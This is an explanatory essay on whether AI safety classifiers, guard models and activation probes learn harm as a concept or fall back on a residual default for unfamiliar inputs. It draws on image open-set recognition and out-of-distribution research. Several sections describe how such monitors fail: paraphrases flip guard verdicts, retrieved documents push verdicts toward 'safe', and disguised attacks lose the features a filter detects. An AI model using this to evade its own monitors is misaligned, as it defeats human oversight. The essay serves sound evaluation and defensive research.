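# Do safety classifiers learn harm as a concept or as a residual default?

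## What it means to learn a class as a default

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Developers use them to keep a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack, or to catch an AI agent doing something its operators have forbidden. They usually label examples and train a network until its labels match theirs, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. Nobody chooses the rule the network learns, and developers have to study the network separately to find out what it is.

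With only two labels, a classifier can get nearly every example right by learning to recognise one group and giving everything else the other label. The label it gives when it finds no evidence of the group it has learned is its *residual default*. Whether the default is "safe" or "harmful" makes little difference on inputs that resemble the training data, but the default determines the answer for a *novel input*, one unlike the training data (also called out-of-distribution, or OOD). Developers would like the network to learn a *harm concept* instead, an internal representation that tracks whether something is harmful even when the topic, wording and format change.

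### The classifiers and their scores

The language model itself does some of the sorting. Developers train a chatbot to decline harmful requests, and each refusal or answer in effect classifies the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that such training is not yet robust enough, so they turned to detectors that run alongside the model.

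One such detector is a *guard model*, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It reads only text. The four public guards compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), including Meta's Llama Guard 3, have no access to the activations of the model they protect, which are the numbers it computes layer by layer as it reads. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations. The model already computes them, so a probe adds little computation. Kramár and colleagues' probes performed about as well as a Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

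A *monitor* is any classifier that reads a model's conversations or actions to detect misbehaviour, and it can combine several parts. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has three layers, which from lowest to highest are activation probes, a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

All of these produce a verdict, most by comparing a score with a *threshold*. Google DeepMind's probes compute a number from the activations, add a learned constant, convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and flag the input if the result exceeds the threshold. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the FPR.

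Accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, can be high even when a classifier misses every harmful item. For *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained one of their models on a set of tweets, 5.8% of which were hateful. A filter that flagged nothing would be about 94% accurate on those tweets, with a recall of zero.

*AUROC* measures a classifier's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. Google's machine learning lesson *Classification* defines it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example (here, a harmful one) above a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

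All these figures depend on where the test items come from. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so the test items resemble the training items. *Distribution shift* occurs when the test items stop resembling the training items, for example because users write longer messages or attackers invent a new trick.

### One number for two classes

A two-class classifier's verdict depends on a single number. Even if the network has separate outputs for "harmful" and "safe", only the difference between them affects the verdict, so raising one by 2 has the same effect as lowering the other by 2. A correct "harmful" verdict can therefore come from evidence of harm or from a lack of evidence of harmlessness.

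Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show this in a network small enough to inspect directly. They trained it to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel. Images in both classes had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so only the green pixel distinguished the classes. In the trained network, the "no green" output has a positive connection to a channel that reacts to red and blue, and a negative connection to a channel that reacts to green. The network has a *presence feature* for green, a unit that is active when the pattern is present and near zero otherwise. Whenever that unit is inactive, something else pushes the answer towards "no green", and no part of the network detects "no green" as a pattern of its own.

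High accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal such an arrangement. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and a test with the same layout could not have shown which it used. It had learned location, and when the shapes were moved around, it could only guess. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network trained this way learns any feature that is sufficient to separate the classes in its data.

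### Either class can be what is left over

Most moderation schemes list harms and call the rest safe. The tweets used to train HateCheck's models were originally labeled "hateful", "offensive" or "neither", and the researchers merged the last two into "non-hateful". In a larger collection, they also merged "abusive", "spam" and "normal" into "non-hateful". Spam and normal tweets share that label only because neither is hate speech. But the labels don't determine what the network learns. It could still learn to recognize some feature of ordinary tweets and classify everything without that feature as hate.

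An allowlist reverses the scheme by permitting items known to be good and blocking everything else by default, as IEEE's *Whitelists* explains. A related method in machine learning is *one-class learning*, which learns the region that one class occupies from examples of that class alone. *One-Class Classification* (2013) gives the example of a machine whose normal operation is easy to record but most of whose possible faults have never happened. *Open-set recognition* is also related, since the classifier must tell several known categories apart and reject items from categories it never saw in training.

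*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of each default in a guardrail that Uber built for customer-service agents. The same language model ran with different written instructions, so the default here comes from the instructions and not from training. With only a blocklist of forbidden intents, the guardrail caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job. An allowlist of permitted intents raised the share of these requests it caught to 83.3%, and a revised allowlist raised it to 93.5%. All three versions wrongly blocked only about 3.7% of legitimate requests.

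The allowlist's advantage depends on what counts as an error. Many of the out-of-scope requests were ordinary ones meant for a different agent, such as a travel booking sent to a banking assistant. Blocking 93.5% of them is a success if the filter is meant to keep the assistant on topic, but if it is meant to detect harm, every harmless request it blocks is a false alarm. The 3.7% figure excludes these false alarms because the legitimate requests in the test were all within the agent's scope. Pal and colleagues warn that nobody can list every legitimate request, and that incomplete allowlists often block too much. That overblocking is acceptable in filters meant only to catch digressions. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that flags any prompt irrelevant to the scope its operator has set.

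### Three detectors

Suppose that every harmful example in the training data contains a known harm pattern (such as a phrase common in requests for malware), that every harmless example contains a known benign pattern (such as the look of a cooking question), and that no example contains both. Each detector computes a score *s*, the log-odds of harm, so the probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and the detector flags anything that scores above 0.

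Detector A starts with a score of −3 and adds 5 if it finds a known harm pattern. Harmful examples score −3 + 5 = 2, which is a 0.88 probability of harm. Harmless examples stay at −3, a probability of 0.05.

Detector B starts at +3 and subtracts 5 if it finds a known benign pattern. Harmless examples get 3 − 5 = −2, a 0.12 probability of harm. Harmful examples stay at +3, a probability of 0.95.

Both detectors classify the training data perfectly, and both would have an AUROC of 1 on any test set from the same source. On an input with neither pattern, detector A outputs 0.05 and detector B outputs 0.95, whether or not the input is harmful. Both scores indicate high confidence. A user would read A's score as a 95% chance that the input is harmless, and nothing in the output shows that the input is unfamiliar.

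Changing the threshold would not fix either detector. Detector A gives novel inputs the same score as familiar harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch a novel attack would also flag all ordinary traffic. Detector B gives novel inputs the same score as familiar attacks, so a threshold high enough to allow a novel harmless question would also let all of those attacks through.

Like A, detector C starts at −3 and adds 5, but its 5 comes from a feature that responds to harm itself. Novel harmful inputs score 0.88 and novel harmless ones 0.05, so C classifies both correctly.

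Like A, C treats "safe" as the default, so learning "safe" as a residual is not a fault in itself. It may even be sensible, since a recipe and a tax question have little in common except that neither is harmful. A's problem is that its harm feature covers only the harms in its training data.

A network can of course learn familiar patterns for both classes. Let it add 2.5 for a known harm pattern, subtract 2.5 for a known benign one, and start from zero. The training examples then get 0.92 and 0.08, and an input with neither pattern lands on exactly 0.5. Any small constant tips it to one side, after which it treats novel inputs the way A or B does. (Which constant a real network settles on depends on its training loss and its mix of examples.)

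An experiment on skin cancer images produced a network much like detector B. Hesse and colleagues copied a quirk of a real dataset by adding a colourful patch to every benign lesion in the training images and to none of the malignant ones. The network was 99% accurate on test images with the same arrangement. On images with no patches, it labelled 99% of the malignant lesions correctly but only 4% of the benign ones. It had learned to recognise the patch and labelled nearly every image without one as malignant. Testing it only on new images of malignant lesions would not have revealed this problem.

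### Novel harm and novel harmlessness

The probabilities of harm that the three detectors assign are these:

| Input | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiar harmless | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Novel harmful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Novel harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The lower half shows a test that anyone can run on any safety classifier. The test measures recall on novel harmful inputs and FPR on novel harmless ones. Both measures are needed to identify C, because B also flags all the novel harmful inputs and A also lets all the novel harmless ones through.

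AUROC can replace the pair if the harmful and harmless items are both novel. Detectors A and B each give all novel inputs a single score, so each gets an AUROC of 0.5, while C gets 1. But if a tester mixes novel attacks with familiar harmless traffic, B also gets 1, because it scores novel inputs at 0.95 and familiar harmless ones at 0.12. Detector A gets a similarly misleading 1 when the tester mixes familiar attacks with novel harmless questions. A high AUROC "under distribution shift" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the harmful items, the harmless items or both were novel.

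In practice, testers often have better data on one kind of input, harmful or harmless, than on the other. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short inputs, then used long ones to measure missed attacks in one test set and false alarms on random user traffic in another. That covers both kinds of input for length. For jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request to get it past the safeguards, their test set contains only attacks. A probe that flagged everything written in a jailbreak's style would do well on it. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists some public benchmarks that include both kinds of input, such as XSTest, which balances safe and genuinely harmful queries.

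A classifier's overall accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of test sentences. Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial filters around the turn of 2021. Two Hat's SiftNinja labelled 86.6% of non-hateful sentences correctly but only 9.0% of hateful ones. Google Jigsaw's Perspective labelled 48.2% of non-hateful sentences and 89.5% of hateful ones correctly. Perspective's overall accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 33.2% for SiftNinja, but more than two thirds of the test sentences were hateful. With the proportions reversed, SiftNinja would have come out slightly ahead, at about 62% to 61%.

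### Changing the surface and changing the network

The two cells show how a classifier treats unfamiliar material, but not which features it relies on. Two further kinds of evidence help identify those features.

One test is to change either the wording of an input or its harmfulness while keeping the other fixed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed small edits like these for language tasks in general, and HateCheck applies them to hate speech. Each of its non-hateful sentences is a minimal rewrite of a hateful one, so that "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". When the rewrite kept the hateful words but negated the statement, as in "No [group] deserves to die", the Perspective filter got only 3.8% right and flagged the rest as hateful.

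Paraphrase tests instead change the wording and try to keep the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword chatbot responses and counted how often at least one rewording reversed a guard model's verdict. Across six guards, 36% to 75% of the confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped, against fewer than 1% of the confident "safe" ones. Detector A would behave this way because it outputs "harmful" only when it finds a pattern, which rewording can break, and outputs "safe" by default.

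That reading is tentative for several reasons. Some guards had flip rates of exactly 50% or 75%, so they probably gave very few confident "unsafe" verdicts to begin with. The same small model wrote and checked the rewordings, and it was not a very good judge of meaning. One rewording changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard may be right to rate the new version safer. The asymmetry also shrinks in unfamiliar styles such as pirate talk and legalese. In those styles, the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian reversed 49% of its confident "safe" verdicts and 27% of its confident "unsafe" ones, which looks more like B.

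A surface test sometimes shows a drift without showing its cause. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines guards that receive a query together with retrieved documents. Adding the documents changed some verdicts, and most of the changes were towards "safe". On unsafe queries, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, and on safe queries about two thirds were from wrong to right. The researchers offer two explanations, and both are consistent with the verdicts alone. The guards may associate benign informational text with safe content, which would be a learned benign pattern as in detector B. Or the extra complexity may leave them uncertain, so that they default to "safe", as in detector A.

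It also matters that researchers change the input themselves, because a correlation alone doesn't show what caused a classifier's decision. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard over the recorded steps of AI agents, blocked 74% of the safe records that contained a certain text marker and 0.4% of those that didn't. The two groups of records differed in other ways, so the researchers treated the gap only as a reason to intervene. When they edited cues directly, Haiku's blocking changed, and the effect was distinct from that of a placebo formatting edit.

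The other kind of evidence comes from intervening on the network's internal features. Switching off the harm unit in detector A lowers the harm score of a familiar attack from 0.88 to 0.05. Switching off the benign unit in detector B raises the score of a familiar harmless message from 0.12 to 0.95 and leaves the attacks' scores unchanged. The intervention shows which class has a presence feature. Distinguishing A from C still requires novel inputs, because both lose their "harmful" verdicts when the harm unit is switched off.

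Hesse and colleagues did something similar, but edited the images instead of the internal units. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They pasted small patches into photographs and measured activations in the final layer of several image classifiers. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 on the photographs that excited each unit most. Random patches lowered it to 2.68, and patches chosen to inhibit the unit lowered it to 0.94. So ordinary image networks do use absences, though the effect was much weaker in a vision transformer, a newer design.

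### Concepts by degree

Not every classifier is clearly an A, a B or a C, because "concept" is a matter of degree. Hesse and colleagues treat a concept as a family of input patterns that share a common effect on a neuron. Detector A has a concept in that sense, though one much narrower than harm. One can imagine widening it step by step, from a phrase to its paraphrases, then to other languages and to crimes nobody has yet described, with no obvious step at which A turns into C.

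Real classifiers hold up under some changes and fail under others. Perspective did very badly on negation, but it correctly classified 100% of hateful sentences with profanity and 98% of harmless ones with profanity, so it was not simply matching swear words. It did much worse on slurs, and it misclassified most cases in which people use a slur for their own group. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a guard that, in three of four cases, performed about as well without training on a given risk topic as with it. What that guard learned therefore applies to some topics it wasn't trained on, though perhaps not to all of them.

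Passing a test of this kind proves less than failing one, because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good score on one of their tests shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness. They also left out humour, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Any test of novel inputs has to leave out such disputed cases, since people must be able to agree on whether each input is harmful before the classifier sees it.

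## Image classifiers shown unfamiliar objects

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem before chatbots had safety filters. A network trained to name ten kinds of object will give one of those ten names to any picture. The usual tests did not expose this, because every test picture belonged to one of the ten classes. Open-set recognition adds pictures from unseen classes to the test, which the classifier should reject.

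Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They begin by noting that negative examples are harder to sample than positive ones, quoting two earlier researchers: "each negative example is negative in its own way". A biologist who wants to detect one species of fish can collect pictures of it, but nobody can collect a fair sample of everything else a camera might see.

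### Territory far from any example

A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary placed as far from both as possible. In Scheirer and colleagues' illustration, the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs. The classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier labels it "dog" even though the training data contained no raccoons.

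They use the term *open space* for the region far from known examples, and define the *open space risk* of a classifier *f* as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that gets the class's label, and S is a large ball containing both O and the class's training examples. The result is the fraction of the region labelled as the class that lies far from any example of the class.

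Suppose a classifier measures a single quantity between 0 and 100, and all the training dogs fall between 4 and 6. A single boundary at 3 labels everything from 3 to 100 "dog". Of those 97 units, 95 are open space, so the open space risk is 0.98. Adding a second boundary at 7 shrinks the dog region to 4 units, 2 of them open space, and the risk drops to 0.5. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier adds a second boundary in roughly this way. It minimises the open space risk plus a weighted measure of training error.

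Open space risk is measured for one class at a time. Detector A in the previous section outputs "harmful" only where it finds a known harm pattern, so its open space risk for "harmful" is low, but it labels unfamiliar inputs "safe". Detector B does the reverse. With only two labels, assigning less open space to one means assigning more to the other. A third label, "unknown", would avoid this if the classifier could tell when to use it.

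### Scores for rejecting the unknown

An image network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest way to screen out unknowns is to reject any image whose highest probability is below a set minimum. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling" images, artificial patterns that networks confidently mistake for objects.

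Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 8, 2 and 2 give the top class a probability of 0.995, and so do logits of 2, −4 and −4. The *maximum-logit score* is the largest logit, S(x) = max_k ℓ_k(x). It keeps the overall level that softmax discards, so it is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. The system rejects any image that scores below a threshold. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that such simple scores perform about as well as methods designed specially for the task.

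No score works against every possible unknown, however. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, considered a learner that trains only on known classes and then faces a mixture in which a share α of the inputs are unknown. Its expected error is

(1 − α) × (error on knowns) + α × (error on unknowns)

The training data contain no information about α, the share of test images that come from unknown classes. The learner therefore produces the same classifier for every α, and that classifier's error plotted against α is a straight line. If some images could come from either a known or an unknown class, rejecting them reduces error only when unknowns are common. The best classifier then changes with α, and the lowest achievable error follows a bent line. No single classifier can match that line everywhere, even with unlimited training data. Fang and colleagues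 used this argument to prove that detecting unknowns is not learnable in general, for any non-trivial family of classifiers.

Even when the unknowns can be anything that does not overlap with the knowns, fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A suitable family of classifiers can learn to detect unknowns that keep some minimum distance from the knowns, as photographs do from handwritten digits. Classifiers may still be unable to learn to detect unknowns that resemble the knowns.

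*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version by the same group, proves a similar impossibility for AUROC, so ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they are, instead of sorting them into familiar and unfamiliar, does not help. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which unknowns matter. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) separates a strict standard of learnability from a looser one, which roughly lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the looser standard. Even so, a detector that works in practice must do so because of something about the unknowns it happens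 to encounter.

### Missing familiar features

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that image networks identify novel objects mainly by their lack of familiar features, rather than by detecting anything new in the picture.

Their argument starts from the logit for class *k*, which is a weighted sum, ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j, where z_j is the activation of feature *j* in the network's last internal layer and w_kj is that feature's weight for the class. If most of the features are presence features, a novel object activates few of those with positive weights. Every class then gets a low logit, so the maximum logit is low too.

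To test whether activations behave this way, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then showed it images from all ten. On average, about 10 features had an activation above 1 for images from the known classes, compared with 6 for novel images. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the known classes formed six clusters around the edge, and the novel images were mostly in the middle. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show whether the missing features describe the object or its surroundings.

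The next experiment addressed that with photographs from PASCAL, a dataset that includes an outline of each object. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and treated seven others, including cats and cars, as novel. Only 3,794 PASCAL images were usable, so they added about 295,000 from the larger ImageNet collection for training. They blurred the object in each known image, left the surroundings sharp, and measured how much each feature's activation changed. If blurring lowered a feature's activation by more than 0.02 on average, they counted it as a presence feature for that class. If blurring raised the activation by more than 0.02, they counted it as an *absence feature*, which is more active when the pattern is missing.

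Combining this with the sign of the feature's weight gives four types. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the logit for one novel image, compared with the average for known images of the class. That image had the lowest maximum logit of the novel images, so it was by that measure the most novel.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Logit when the object is blurred | Reduction for the most novel-looking image |
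|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises | 0.130 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the total reduction. The negative presence effect was tiny, whereas it would probably have been large if the network had detected something new in the picture and treated it as evidence against the class.

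Dietterich and Guyer extended the calculation from one extreme image to all 857 novel images and found that positive presence features explained nearly all of the variation in the score. At the other end of the range, the novel images with the highest scores activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known image did.

In this network, a positive weight means that the feature favours a class relative to the others, because each feature's weights added up to almost zero across the classes. Otherwise the sign of a weight could be arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the training loss.

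If the hypothesis is right, "unknown" is itself a residual default in these systems.

### Hidden objects and near relatives

The hypothesis predicts that a known object will look novel when something hides part of it. Blurring is an extreme version of hiding, so the PASCAL images provide a test. The AUROC for known against novel objects was 0.671 with sharp pictures. It fell to 0.540, not much better than chance, when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects.

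The opposite error should occur when a picture contains both a familiar object and a novel one. The familiar object activates its usual features, the maximum logit stays high, and the system misses the novel object. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this failure from their hypothesis but did not test the prediction. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that an attacker could hide a novel object by planting familiar features in the background.

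If detection depends on familiar features, learning better features for familiar things should also make unfamiliar ones easier to spot. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100 and tested how well it could distinguish them from 10 novel classes, which gave an AUROC of 0.757. When they also trained it on the remaining 80 classes, the AUROC rose to 0.886, even though the score still used only the logits of the original 10. The novel images still activated fewer features than the known ones. So the extra training seems to have produced more specific features for the known classes, and detection still relied on their absence. With the same extra training, a method that measures the distance to the nearest class average across all the features reached only 0.588.

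More specific features help less when the novel class shares most of its features with a known one. Lang and colleagues measured this with photographs of plants and animals. They trained networks on 745 bird species and sorted the unseen species by their distance from the nearest known one in the biological classification. For new birds from the same genus as a known species, the AUROC of the maximum-logit score was 68.0 on a scale of 100, compared with 75.3 for a network trained on 1,501 insect species. Detection mostly improved with distance. Lang and colleagues call the failure on close relatives the "familiarity trap", because the network confidently mistakes the new species for its relative.

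An odd exception was the most distant group, plants and fungi, for which detection got worse again. The researchers suggest this is probably because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the network had already seen them without ever having a label for them.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct this problem by penalising features shared across whole groups of related species. The AUROC for birds of the same genus rose from 68.0 to 69.9, but detection of more distant species, which are easier to detect, got worse. This trade-off is roughly what one would expect from Fang and colleagues' results.

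### Evidence that the logit discards

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept that existing detectors rely on the absence of familiar features, but they blame the last step of the computation more than the features themselves. Each class has near-zero weights on many features that matter only for other classes. If a novel object has a dog's fur and a car's wheels, the network detects the wheels, but they hardly affect the "dog" logit, which stays high because of the fur. Their *attenuation hypothesis* is that the small weights that help tell known classes apart also discard information about novelty.

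Their method, also called COSTARR, puts that information back. It compares the image's features, both before and after weighting, with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. In one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 8.959. The unknown images that the network assigned to that class most confidently averaged 8.143, so the logits barely separated the two groups. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones. These averages do not show how much the groups overlap, but COSTARR also beat earlier methods in large tests on five network architectures, and it needed both sets of features to do so.

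Rabinowitz and colleagues also cast doubt on part of the earlier evidence. Some researchers have found weaker activations for novel images and others have found stronger ones, with no consistent pattern across networks and classes. The difference Dietterich and Guyer found, 10 active features against 6, may therefore be limited to networks like the one they trained.

None of this refutes the familiarity hypothesis, because COSTARR still scores an image by its resemblance to familiar class averages.

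It can detect an unexpected combination of features the network already has, but not a pattern for which the network learned no feature. It does show that a network's activations can contain evidence of novelty that its classification does not reflect.

### A class for everything else

Developers can also add a "background" class and train the network on examples of unfamiliar objects it should reject, in the hope that it will assign other unfamiliar objects to that class too. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) tested this by using different unfamiliar objects for training and testing.

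They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the background. The table shows the share of digits it classified correctly when they set the threshold so that 1% of the unknown images passed as digits.

| Unknown images in the test | No background class | Background class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% |
| NotMNIST, a set of letters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% |
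| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% |

The background class helped in all three cases, most with Devanagari, a script absent from the network's training data. But the network still placed many Devanagari characters among the digits. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, which requires all unknowns to share one region of the network's feature space, even those that look like a 3 or a 7.

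The last column shows their alternative, which has no background class. Its training loss for a background example is −(1/C) Σ_c log S_c, where C is the number of known classes and S_c is the probability the network gives to class *c*. The loss is lowest when every class gets the same probability, so with ten digits the network learns to assign 0.1 to each. In effect, the developers themselves choose a default that expresses uncertainty.

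Both approaches worked less well on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, used half of the CIFAR-100 categories as background, and tested it on the other half. At the same 1% threshold, the background class raised the share of correctly classified known images from 23.4% to 34.3%. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which were less like anything in the background categories, the background class raised the share only from 46.0% to 48.0%, and the alternative loss lowered it to 42.8%.

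Training with letters as the background protected the digit network against photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters. Photographs look so unlike digits that a network can reject them without learning much about what makes a digit. Letters are made of strokes similar to those in digits, so a network has to learn finer distinctions to reject them, and these also let it reject photographs.

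Object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, have used background classes for years. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) showed pictures of elephants to detectors that had learned 20 classes, none of them elephants. Faster R-CNN, which has a background class, labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. RetinaNet, which scores each known class separately, gave the same label with a score of 0.77. Neither design puts a limit on open space risk, the risk of assigning a known class to something far from the training examples. Detectors with a background class do not compare its probability with the others when they run, because it tends to exceed the probability of the correct class for known objects too.

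Annotators for object detection label only the objects on their list, and training treats everything else in the picture as background, including unlisted objects. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* points out that this teaches the detector to ignore those objects and keeps it from learning what objects have in common.

### From pictures to text

Much of the same arithmetic applies to text classifiers. They also usually end in a weighted sum of learned features, so they can assign a label because features are missing. Fang and colleagues' proofs apply to lists of numbers, whether or not those numbers describe an image, so nobody can guarantee that a text filter will recognise every kind of unfamiliar input.

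If "safe" examples work like a background class, the results on background training suggest that a filter will learn little from recipes and holiday plans about where harm begins. The digit network likewise learned little about letters from photographs. The filter should learn more from harmless questions about poisons or malware. A harmful message that annotators overlooked and left among the safe examples would have the same effect as an unlisted object in a photograph. These expectations are reasonable for text, but the image experiments cannot confirm them.

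An open-set system only has to reject a novel image, whereas a safety classifier has to decide whether a novel input is harmful. A high AUROC for detecting novelty doesn't measure how well a classifier makes that decision.

The same loss of features can have opposite consequences. When a partly hidden dog loses its familiar features, the image system labels it "unknown", which is a cautious mistake. A disguised attack may lose its familiar features too, but detector A then outputs "safe". A harmful request buried in an ordinary document resembles a novel object beside a familiar one only loosely, because one familiar object is enough to keep the maximum logit high, while a two-label filter adds up evidence for both labels and its output depends on the weights.

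The networks also differ in their training. Dietterich and Guyer tested networks trained on between 6 and 1,000 image classes, while guard models and probes build on language models trained on vast amounts of text. An attack missing from the filter's training data may therefore still be familiar to the underlying model. The increase from 0.757 to 0.886 with 80 extra classes is some evidence that such broad training helps, but those classes were labelled and came from the same image collection. The simple picture of presence features also assumes that activations are zero when a pattern is absent, which is not always true inside a language model. When few of the learned features respond, a text filter's output depends largely on the constant its score acquired in training.

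## Why networks fall back to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can often use the training labels alone to calculate the constant answer that a network falls back on when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

Many researchers expected networks to behave erratically on such inputs and to be confidently wrong about them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. When the inputs have many dimensions, as images do, a network's predictions often drift towards a single value as the inputs become less like the training data. That value is usually close to the *optimal constant solution* (OCS), the single prediction that would have the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

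f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example *i*, and L is the training loss. The formula does not include the inputs.

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If a share π of the examples is harmful and the network always predicts a harm probability of *p*, the average loss is

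−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

A network that can't use its input to tell harmful examples from harmless ones minimizes its average cross-entropy loss by always predicting the share of harmful examples in its training data. If 10% of the examples are harmful, always predicting 0.10 gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.50.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data. For example, they showed sketches to networks trained on photographs, and skin images from one country to networks trained on skin images from another. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was a transformer. Some networks learned to classify with the cross-entropy loss. Others learned to predict rewards with mean squared error, for which the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the average reward.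 A third group used the Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss to predict a quantity, such as a person's age, along with a margin of uncertainty.

They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple second classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The OOD score was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source. It is 0.5 when the two sets look the same and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. Predictions generally moved closer to the OCS as the score rose, fairly consistently for all three losses.

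In tests on digits and small photographs, networks that predicted a margin of uncertainty gave wider margins as the inputs became less familiar. This suggests that their outputs were not simply shrinking toward zero, although logits near zero would also give cautious probabilities.

The OOD score would be misleadingly high for a test set made up of one unusual kind of training example, because the network handles that kind well.

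Kang and colleagues' experiments provide little direct evidence about text filters. Only one of their eight datasets was text, a set of Amazon reviews that they classified with DistilBERT, a small language model. The shifted test set came from different users, and to make the shift larger they kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less sure of their mistakes than of their correct answers, so these predictions would probably have been closer to the OCS even if the reviews had been familiar.

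### Signals that fade through the layers

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations by learned weights and adds *bias terms*, constants that don't depend on the input. During training, the activations and weights come to share a few directions. The activations of a novel input point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights produces a smaller signal. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the bias terms largely determine the output.

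Kang and colleagues checked each step with rotated digits and noisy photographs. The more they distorted the images, the smaller the signals became in the later layers, and the less the activations overlapped with the main directions of the weights. They then worked out what the networks would output if the activations at a late layer were all zero, leaving only the constants. The result closely matched the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends when they tested it on sketches. (Weak activations for novel objects are also what the familiarity hypothesis predicts.)

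"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" proves part of this for a simplified network with two labels, +1 and −1, and a single bias term in the last layer. That bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore approximates the optimal constant solution (OCS) only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Developers who add many harmless near-copies of harmful requests may well change the mix at the boundary more than they change the overall mix.

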